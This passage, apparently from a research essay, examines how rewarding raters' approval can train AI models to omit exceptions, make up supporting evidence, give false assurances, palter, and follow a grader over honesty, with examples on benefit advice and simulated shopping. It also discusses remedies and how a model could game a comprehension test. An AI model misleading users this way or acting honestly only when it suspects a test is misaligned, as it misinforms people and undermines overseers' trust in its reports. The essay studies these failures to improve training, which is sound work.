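Lang and colleagues do not discuss public services, so applying their theory to a late grant application goes beyond what they showed. The rater again lacks the rulebook, so when an answer mentions no exception, the rater cannot tell whether there was none to report or the model left it out. The same was true of the log that did not mention CUDA.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a complete, correct and concise answer is worth 10 to the woman who was in hospital, and an answer that omits the exception is worth nothing. The rater thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is complete and a 60% chance that the exception in answer B is real. Answer C adds the full text of the regulation and five links to answer B. It convinces the rater, but some applicants stop reading before they reach the advice to send the form.

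| Answer | Rater's estimate | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, the deadline only | 7 | 0 |
| B, with the exception | 6 | 10 |
| C, with the exception and proof | 8 | 8 |

If the model can write only A and B, training selects A, which is deceptive inflation. If it can also write C, training selects C. This is overjustification, because the extra proof removes the rater's doubts but makes the answer somewhat worse for the applicant. C is still far better for her than A. A developer who can't avoid both faults should usually prefer an answer with too much proof of a real exception to one that omits the exception.

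The comparison with the log file is inexact. The agent observes whether CUDA failed to install, whereas a language model may leave out the good-cause rule because it never learned it. The person rating the installation also wants the software, but a rater of answers usually has no grant at stake. Lang and colleagues also exclude systems that report their own results to the rater, and an answer to a citizen is close to such a report. This difference probably makes the problem worse, because the model writes nearly everything the rater sees.

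### Ten sentences to divide

The two faults depend on the rater's mistaken beliefs. Approval and disclosure can also separate when a rater sees both the signals of openness and the disclosure but weights them wrongly. The following invented model illustrates this.

An answer has ten sentences. Of these, s signal openness, for example with a friendly opening or a pointer to an official page, and d disclose the rule, the official's discretion or the remaining uncertainty. The rater's score and the citizen's benefit are:

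score = 3√s + √d

benefit = √s + 3√d

Because of the square roots, each additional sentence of the same kind adds less than the one before. The rater and the citizen both value both kinds of sentence, but the rater weights signals three times as heavily as disclosure, and the citizen does the reverse.

With five sentences of each kind, score and benefit are both 4√5, or 8.94. To find the split with the highest score, replace d with 10 − s and see how the score changes as s grows. Its rate of change is

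3/(2√s) − 1/(2√d)

This is positive when 3√d is greater than √s, which means when 9d is greater than s. The score therefore rises until s = 9d. Since s and d add up to ten, that happens at s = 9 and d = 1, where the score is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 and the benefit is 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Compared with the even split, the rater's score is 12% higher and the citizen's benefit is a third lower.

Because the rater gives signals three times the weight of disclosure, the best-scoring answer has nine times as many signals as disclosures. If the weights are a for signals and b for disclosure, the best-scoring ratio of s to d is (a/b)². A rater who gave signals only twice the weight would still get eight signals and two disclosures, with a benefit of 7.07. The squaring results from the choice of square roots and is not a general law, but the example shows that a moderate bias in ratings can become a large one in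 answers.

If the rater can check the rulebook and gives both kinds of sentence equal weight, the score is 2√s + 2√d. Its rate of change is 1/√s − 1/√d, which is zero when s = d, so an even split now gives the highest score. The citizen's benefit is then 8.94. This is an improvement, but the ideal for the citizen is one signal and nine disclosures, which gives a benefit of 10.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding the part of a job that an employer can measure may draw effort away from the part the employer can't. The employer may then do better to reward the measurable part less than it could. Likewise, a developer might give raters' scores for clarity a low weight even if those scores are accurate.

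Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend this result to AI training with any number of qualities. They assume a fixed budget of effort, diminishing returns and an evaluation that misses some qualities, and prove that the missed qualities generally get less effort than is ideal, and never more. The distortion they describe as inevitable is relative to an ideal model, not the model before training, so training could still improve every quality. The distortion could also be very small.

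In their model, behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the true goal, which the AI may have learned in other ways. If each counts for half in the ten-sentence example, the weight on signals becomes (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the weight on disclosure also becomes 2. This gives the even split again, this time with no change in the rater.

### Why a good correlation may not last

Before training, the score in the ten-sentence model could look like a good guide to benefit. Suppose the original model writes the six answers below equally often, and they also contain filler, which helps neither the rater nor the citizen.

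| Signals | Disclosures | Filler | Score | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4.41 | 5.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 5.24 | 4.41 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5.97 | 6.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6.61 | 5.97 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 8.24 | 8.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 8.71 | 8.24 |

The correlation between score and benefit is 0.91, mainly because answers with less filler do better on both. Picking the answer with the highest score would give the citizen a benefit of 8.24, well above the average of 6.53. But once training has replaced all the filler, the score can rise further only if signals replace disclosures. With nine signals and one disclosure, the benefit is 6, below the average before training.

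Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as a case where a score correlates with the true goal across the original model's behaviour, but optimizing the score produces a worse result on the true goal than the original model did. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise it, the cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while drivers on the ramps remained stuck.

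*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also describes a benefit that rises and then falls. Its example is a recommendation system that divides limited resources among advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. If the designers reward only some of these, total value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from the rest. If the process settles, the unrewarded qualities end at their lowest possible level. In the ten-sentence model, by contrast, one disclosure remains because the rater gives disclosure some weight. With no weight on it, all ten sentences would be signals and the benefit would be 3.16. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that curves measured in real training look very similar to those from this kind of model.

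The correlation can also fail when there is no limited budget to divide. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the score as the true value plus an unrelated error and examine what happens when someone keeps only the highest-scoring options. If the error is normally distributed, so that very large errors are extremely rare, the correlation between score and true value weakens among those options but stays positive. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, the top scores come mostly from errors, and keeping fewer options can lower their true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in this second case a correlation of 0.9 justifies narrowing the options to roughly the top half but no further, and that safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

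It is therefore important to know whether a few answers badly mislead raters, which an average correlation can't show. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how such answers can reverse the effect of training. The paper studies models that agree with users' false beliefs, but its theorem covers any trait. Idealised preference training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so a trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with that factor across the original model's answers.

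For example, suppose half of a model's answers omit an exception. Answers that include the exception all score 1. Of those that omit it, 90% score 0 and 10% are so polished that they score 4. The answers that omit it have a lower average score (0.4), and under a strong penalty (β = 4) their share falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. Under a weaker penalty (β = 1), the polished answers become much more common, and the share of omissions rises to 70%. A developer who tried the stronger penalty first would conclude that training reduces omissions.

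A similar reversal can happen in real training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a related calculation to rank changes to a reward model by how much they would widen the gap between score and quality. The ranking was nearly right over the first 30 steps of training, but for one set of changes it had reversed by step 200.

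### When the argument fails

The ten-sentence model assumes that a signal of openness can appear without any disclosure, which is true of a friendly opening but not of every signal. If each signal has to accompany a disclosure, as when a system permits a link only beside a statement that the linked page supports, then s can't exceed d. The score still rises with s, but s can't go above 5, so the even split scores highest even though the rater is just as biased. If a single sentence both sounds open and discloses the exception, there is no trade-off. Kerr and colleagues' balanced message about nuclear power seems to have done both, since readers rated it as more open and it contained more about the drawbacks.

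The argument also weakens if raters can check the answers. With a rulebook, the rater of answer A would see that the exception was missing. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the model behaved would guess right on average, so the gap between estimate and truth would disappear. But the model changes during training, so a rater's idea of how often it leaves things out may soon be out of date.

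If raters can't see more, the developer could try to account for what they believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater thinks the AI did, rather than of what it did. Under this approach, someone who chose answer A believing that the grant had no exceptions was approving a complete answer, not an omission. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases. Training that included the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices were consistent with more than one goal, and the agent kept hiding errors. They also gave the training procedure the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer would have.

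Finally, the harm is limited if training stays close to the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for how much the true goal must improve:

gain in benefit / spread of benefit ≥ (1/c) × (gain in score / spread of score − √((1 − c²) × D))

In this formula, c is the correlation before training, each spread is a standard deviation under the original model, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. If the model learns to always write the highest-scoring of the six answers in the table, D is 5 and the formula guarantees the citizen a gain of about 0.8. The actual gain is 1.7. The original model never wrote an answer with nine signals and one disclosure, so if the trained model writes one, D is infinite and the formula no longer guarantees a gain.

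This supports keeping a penalty for distance from the original model, as developers already do. But Laidlaw and colleagues argue that D is a better measure of that distance than the usual one because it grows much faster when a model writes things the original almost never would. In their language-model experiment, training with either penalty kept quality slightly above the original model's, and training without a penalty pushed it far below. They measured quality with a larger reward model, so the experiment can't show whether anyone was better informed.

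Keeping the trained model close to the original protects disclosure only to the extent that the original discloses exceptions. If the original seldom omits them, training has little to amplify. In the example with the polished answers, if omissions started at 1% instead of 50%, training with β = 1 would raise them to only about 2%. But if the original already leaves out the good-cause rule in nearly every answer, a strong penalty for distance will help preserve that omission.

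## Training experiments

Several research teams have rewarded a model for winning raters' approval and then checked its answers against facts the raters had missed or never saw. No published study appears to have done this with citizens' ratings of transparency. The evidence comes from experiments on reading questions, computer programs and online shopping. Some newer experiments reward the model for what readers learn or how their decisions turn out.

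### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models that are now several generations old. One, built on Llama 2 7B, answered questions about passages of nearly 4,000 words by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other, built on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs to solve puzzles. The researchers knew the right answer to every reading question and had an average of 34 tests that each program had to pass.

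The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a task-specific reward model and once with a general one. The task-specific model had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the set. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked a program by running two or three simple tests. It agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

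New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Approval rose in all three runs, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

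| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in wrong answers approved (points, calculated) | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |
| Change in right answers approved (points, calculated) | −4.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

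The last two rows separate the extra approval into its parts, as shares of all answers. Approval is the sum of right and wrong answers approved, while errors consist of wrong answers approved and right answers rejected. If correctness stays the same, then

change in wrong answers approved = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

In the programming run, practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which explains how the false positive rate could rise by 24 points when approval rose by only 6. (If correctness improved slightly, the figures for wrong answers would be a little lower.)

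The trained reading model was better at making up evidence. Both versions invented support for wrong answers, but what the original model invented was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it might start out defending one answer and end up defending the other. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with precise figures on the British and Australian economies, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

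The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set, and its structure made the error easier to find.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the run, error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators.

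However, the evaluators had only three minutes, and a passage of that length takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so they had the evidence but not the time to use it. They were much like the rater with a partial view in Lang and colleagues' theory. For answers about benefits, giving raters the rulebook may therefore achieve little unless they also have time to find the relevant rule.

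As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded correctness itself. Correctness rose, so the training procedure worked and the models had room to improve. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the approval rewards. A developer tracking only approval would have judged this training the least successful, though it was the only kind that clearly improved the answers.

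On the reading task, the control rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer, so its arguments remained unconvincing and many evaluators marked themselves unsure. A public body that rewarded only the right verdict could get a model that correctly tells the woman with the late heating-grant application to apply, but gives her no reason to believe it.

### False assurances about products

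In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the assistant has information that the user lacks. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In a simulated shop, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks which have a particular feature. The assistant also has a list of product details.

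The researchers varied whether that list gave the cheapest product's feature as present, missing or unspecified, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. They compared a small model, Llama 3 8B, before and after training for the customer's immediate satisfaction. Another language model played the customer during training, so the ratings did not come from real shoppers. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the assistant made each claim, as classified by a language model.

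| Product details | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed the feature was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Missing | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

An older model, Llama 2 7B, changed in the same way. False assurances rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the details were unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was missing.

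The middle row is closest to a citizen's question about an uncertain matter. Before training, the assistant usually admitted that it did not know, but afterwards it did so less than a tenth of the time. Its errors leaned toward good news, because customers are happiest to hear that the cheapest product has what they want. In the heating grant case, a model trained on citizens' satisfaction might likewise invent a good-cause exception at least as readily as it would leave out a real one.

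Training might have made the model confused about the products, but the evidence points to a model that could still tell what was true and stopped reporting it. The researchers asked it a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. After training, it made positive claims far more often even where that probability was low. They summarised the relationship as

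index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285.

This evidence is useful but limited. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The question offered only "yes" and "no", so it couldn't record a belief that the feature was unspecified. The model also had the product details in its instructions, so the test mainly shows that it could still read them.

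Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, became 57.8 percentage points more common in the shop after training. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement". It praised the price, the cord and the bagless design, but did not mention that the details did not specify the filter. Answer A about the heating grant can mislead in the same way.

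Paltering was also linked to worse purchases. The researchers scored each purchase from −1 to 1 by how well it met the customer's needs. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after it. Vague qualifiers such as "some" and "might" were associated with lower scores before training, but not measurably so afterward.

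These counts of paltering and vague language depend on an AI judge, because people hardly agreed on the labels. In a separate study, 1,200 participants judged answers from a wider set of scenarios, with ten people for each judgment. Their agreement was 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for vague qualifiers (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of participants agreed.

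Participants may have disagreed partly because they saw only the customer's question and the answer. They couldn't know what the assistant had left out, so they had to guess whether an answer was paltering. The low agreement doesn't undermine the figures on false assurances, which come from comparing claims with product details. But it suggests that a developer can't prevent paltering just by asking raters to mark it down.

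### Following the grader

Both studies used small models, and larger ones might behave differently. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's much more capable o3 would do what it expected a grader to reward, even if its developer wanted something else. They studied versions of the model saved at four points during one training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and did not include safety training.

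A model that serves the grader behaves like one that serves the developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each saved model version and trained them on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

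| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. If both had been tested only under those conditions, the late version would have looked more honest. A model with this tendency could tell citizens that an official has discretion when their question looks like a test, and leave it out otherwise.

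The gap also widened in a second task, which involved falsifying a report. Across 14 tests on neutral matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the model's average tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law rose during training. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any instruction in the documents.

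Højmark and colleagues caution that the evidence comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks, and that the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The run also didn't test rewarding people's approval. It raises a different concern, that a model may learn to act on what it expects a grader to want. A better reward would reduce the harm but might not remove the tendency.

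### Feedback after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team as *Machine Bullshit*, tries to correct the shop assistant by changing when the customer gives feedback. It argues that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the customer expects to happen next, and that the assistant can raise that expectation with a rosy answer. *RLHS* instead uses hindsight feedback, which the rater gives after seeing what followed from relying on the answer.

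Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and deliberately letting people make bad ones would be unethical, so the researchers simulated the outcome:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as an 8K television, talks to the assistant.
2. The customer buys one of the three products or none.
3. A simulation reveals whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
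5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices with the usual methods.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome. Each kind of advice had 10,000 training comparisons. For ordinary preference training, the researchers left out step 3, so the customer chose before learning how the purchase had turned out.

They also measured how good each decision really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,200 when the cheapest suitable television cost $900 would score 0.75. Satisfaction rose and this score fell as ordinary training went on, while both rose with hindsight feedback.

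The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama 3 8B assistant on 200 people, half with each version. Participants chose whether to ask about the feature or the price, read prepared answers from the assistant, made a decision and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
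| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost identically before they knew the outcome, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained assistant, which led to much better decisions. On average, people using the other assistant would have done better to buy nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen, while first ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant did.

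There were only ten shopping scenarios, each with a clear requirement and an outcome that the buyer could recognise immediately. Dealings with public bodies are often less clear. The woman with the late application might wait weeks for a decision, and a refusal could result from bad advice, a missing document or a strict official.

A more serious problem is that people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A citizen who gives up after reading answer A would receive none either. This kind of hindsight feedback would therefore expose an invented exception, because people would apply and be refused, but would do little to expose one that was left out. To correct answer A, the simulation would have to show the woman what would have happened if she had applied.

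Liang and colleagues tested a version that revealed all the outcome information, and it brought satisfaction and real benefit closer together in the simulated shop. A similar simulation of a public service would need the rulebook and records of decided cases. The researchers argue that even an imperfect simulation helps, provided it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, because the assistant then gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. But the assistant would still learn from the simulation's errors. If the simulated grant office wrongly refused every late application, the assistant would learn that answer A was good advice.

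### Rewarding accurate predictions

Another approach skips the reader's opinion altogether and rewards the answer for what the reader can predict. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, did this with Llama 2 7B and trivia questions. The model received a request for a paragraph on the subject of a question. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward depended on the probability given to the correct one:

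reward = ln(reader's probability for the correct answer)

The average value of this reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the real chances. Suppose there are two possible answers and, on the information the model has, the first is right 70% of the time. A paragraph that leaves the reader 70% sure of the first answer gets an average reward of −0.61. Bluffing that makes the reader 99% sure lowers the average to −1.39, because the penalty is so large when the answer is wrong, and needless hedging that leaves the reader at 50% lowers it to −0.69.

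Before applying the reward, the researchers trained the model to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs in reply to the same request, and another model combined them into a summary that stated each claim with confidence matching how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for instance, the summary would give that name with about 90% confidence. They then trained the first model on these summaries.

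Two small models took the place of human readers in the reward stage because humans would have been too slow. One model listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other assigned probabilities to them. Human readers took part in the final evaluation and were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer.

The researchers compared the new model with the same base model trained to be factually correct. Readers of the new model's paragraphs were right at least as often, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better. Simulated readers showed a similar advantage on science and biomedical questions. The new model's stated confidence also varied widely, so it could help readers decide which claims to check.

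The model also did well on biographies, which it had not been trained on. For these, the researchers checked each claim separately instead of testing a reader, and they attribute part of the higher accuracy to less precise claims. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, for example, the model stated as "certain" that he had had a profound impact on the sport's cars. Such a claim may be true but tell the reader very little. Testing a reader with specific questions guards against this better, because a reader given a vague answer has to guess.

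Band and colleagues point out that many of their model's expressions of confidence were plain percentages, which are easy to interpret, and that trivia questions are only a substitute for the questions people face in real decisions. Officials' discretion also makes this kind of training harder. An answer about whether an official can accept a late application can be checked against the rulebook, but rewarding a calibrated answer about whether a particular office will accept a discharge letter as proof requires data on past decisions.

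### Training a model to confess

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to add a separate confession on request, without changing the answer itself. The confession states whether the model followed its instructions and where it fell short. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the original answer. In tests, the model often admitted to faults that its answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

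This could help with the problem in the simulated shop, where the model claimed the product had a feature even though it seemed able to identify that the feature was missing. After each answer, an agency could ask its assistant whether it had left out anything that might change what the citizen should do. If the confession mentioned a good-cause exception, the system could add it before sending the answer or pass the case to an official.

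A model can only confess to what it can recognise. If it never learned the good-cause rule, it could honestly report no failures, and the woman would still not hear about the exception. The developer also needs to be able to check confessions during training. This is fairly easy for a rule about the format of an answer, but checking for a missing exception would again require the rulebook.

### A comprehension test for citizens' questions

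The remaining step is to try such a reward on questions about public services. A trial could start with a few hundred real rules. For each, caseworkers would invent a citizen and write an answer key covering the rule, the official's discretion and what remains uncertain. They would use decided cases as well as the published guidance, because the guidance may leave out exceptions.

For the heating grant, readers would see the woman's question and the model's answer, and then reply to questions like these:

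- Has the ordinary deadline passed on day 41?
- Can an official accept the application anyway, and for what reasons?
- How likely is acceptance after a hospital stay? And after simply forgetting?
- Is it certain that a discharge letter will be enough proof?
- Would you send the form, and what would you put in the envelope?

Some readers should take the test without seeing an answer, to show how much people already know or guess. Giving everyone the test twice would be cheaper, but readers would learn from the first attempt that there might be an exception.

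The set must include rules with no exceptions, or the model could earn a high reward by inventing them. Suppose readers estimate the probability p that an official can accept a late application, and the score is

score = 1 − (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the rule allows late applications and 0 if it doesn't. Like the logarithm in the trivia experiment, this score rewards accurate probabilities, but a single confident mistake can't produce an unlimited penalty. The table uses invented reader estimates to compare four ways of answering.

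| The model's practice | Reader's estimate | Average score if 60% of rules have an exception | Average score if 20% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never mentions an exception | 10% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Always claims there is one | 90% | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Admits it doesn't know, and gives the share of similar rules with one | 60% or 20% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gives the correct rule | 90% or 10%, as appropriate | 0.99 | 0.99 |

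A model that knows the rule scores by far the highest. A model that doesn't know it scores best in both columns by admitting this, but when exceptions are rare, doing so beats silence by only 0.01. The developer may therefore need to include more rules with exceptions than citizens usually ask about, or give extra weight to cases where an omission would seriously harm someone. However, if the training set has unrealistically many exceptions, an unsure model will overstate how common they are.

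To find out whether the reward matters, researchers could train three copies of the same model, rewarding one for citizens' ratings of transparency, another for readers' test scores and the third for a mixture of the two, and keep everything else the same. New readers would then rate answers from the three copies and the original model, and take the test on rules that were not used in training. If each reader saw one answer, researchers would need roughly 400 readers per copy to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60% correct. That sample size is well within the range of the survey experiments on trust in government.

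The first copy would provide the missing evidence on transparency ratings. If readers rated its answers as more transparent and also scored better on the test, rewarding perceived transparency would have improved disclosure, at least for those rules. If only the ratings rose, the problem seen with reading questions and shopping would also apply to public services.

### How a model could game the test

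A model could learn to fit the test instead of meeting the reader's needs. If every test covers the rule, discretion and uncertainty, the model may add a sentence on each to every answer, even for simple questions about office opening hours. Changing the test questions frequently and including some cases where the best answer is a single sentence would both help.

The substitute reader is another weak point. Training needs far more tests than people can take, so a language model would have to do most of the reading, as in the trivia experiment. The model can find an exception in the ninth paragraph of a dense answer, while the woman may have stopped reading at the second. The developer should regularly give the same answers to people, let them stop reading when they like, and compare their results with the model's. This check matters because most of the automatic comprehension measures in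 Guo and colleagues' study of medical summaries had no significant link with readers' test scores.

Rewarding only the final decision would let a model exploit the reward in a different way. It could exaggerate readers' chances to get them to send the form, which would count as a success in the case of the hospital patient. Giving the same answer to readers who play someone who merely forgot the deadline would reveal the exaggeration.

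Finally, the model may learn to recognise test questions. An invented case with tidy facts and a single hidden exception doesn't look much like a real citizen's message, and the late version of o3 shows how much a model's honesty can depend on what it expects the grader to reward. To check for this, an agency could have caseworkers review a random sample of real conversations, with the citizens' permission, and compare how often the model left out an exception in those conversations and in the test.
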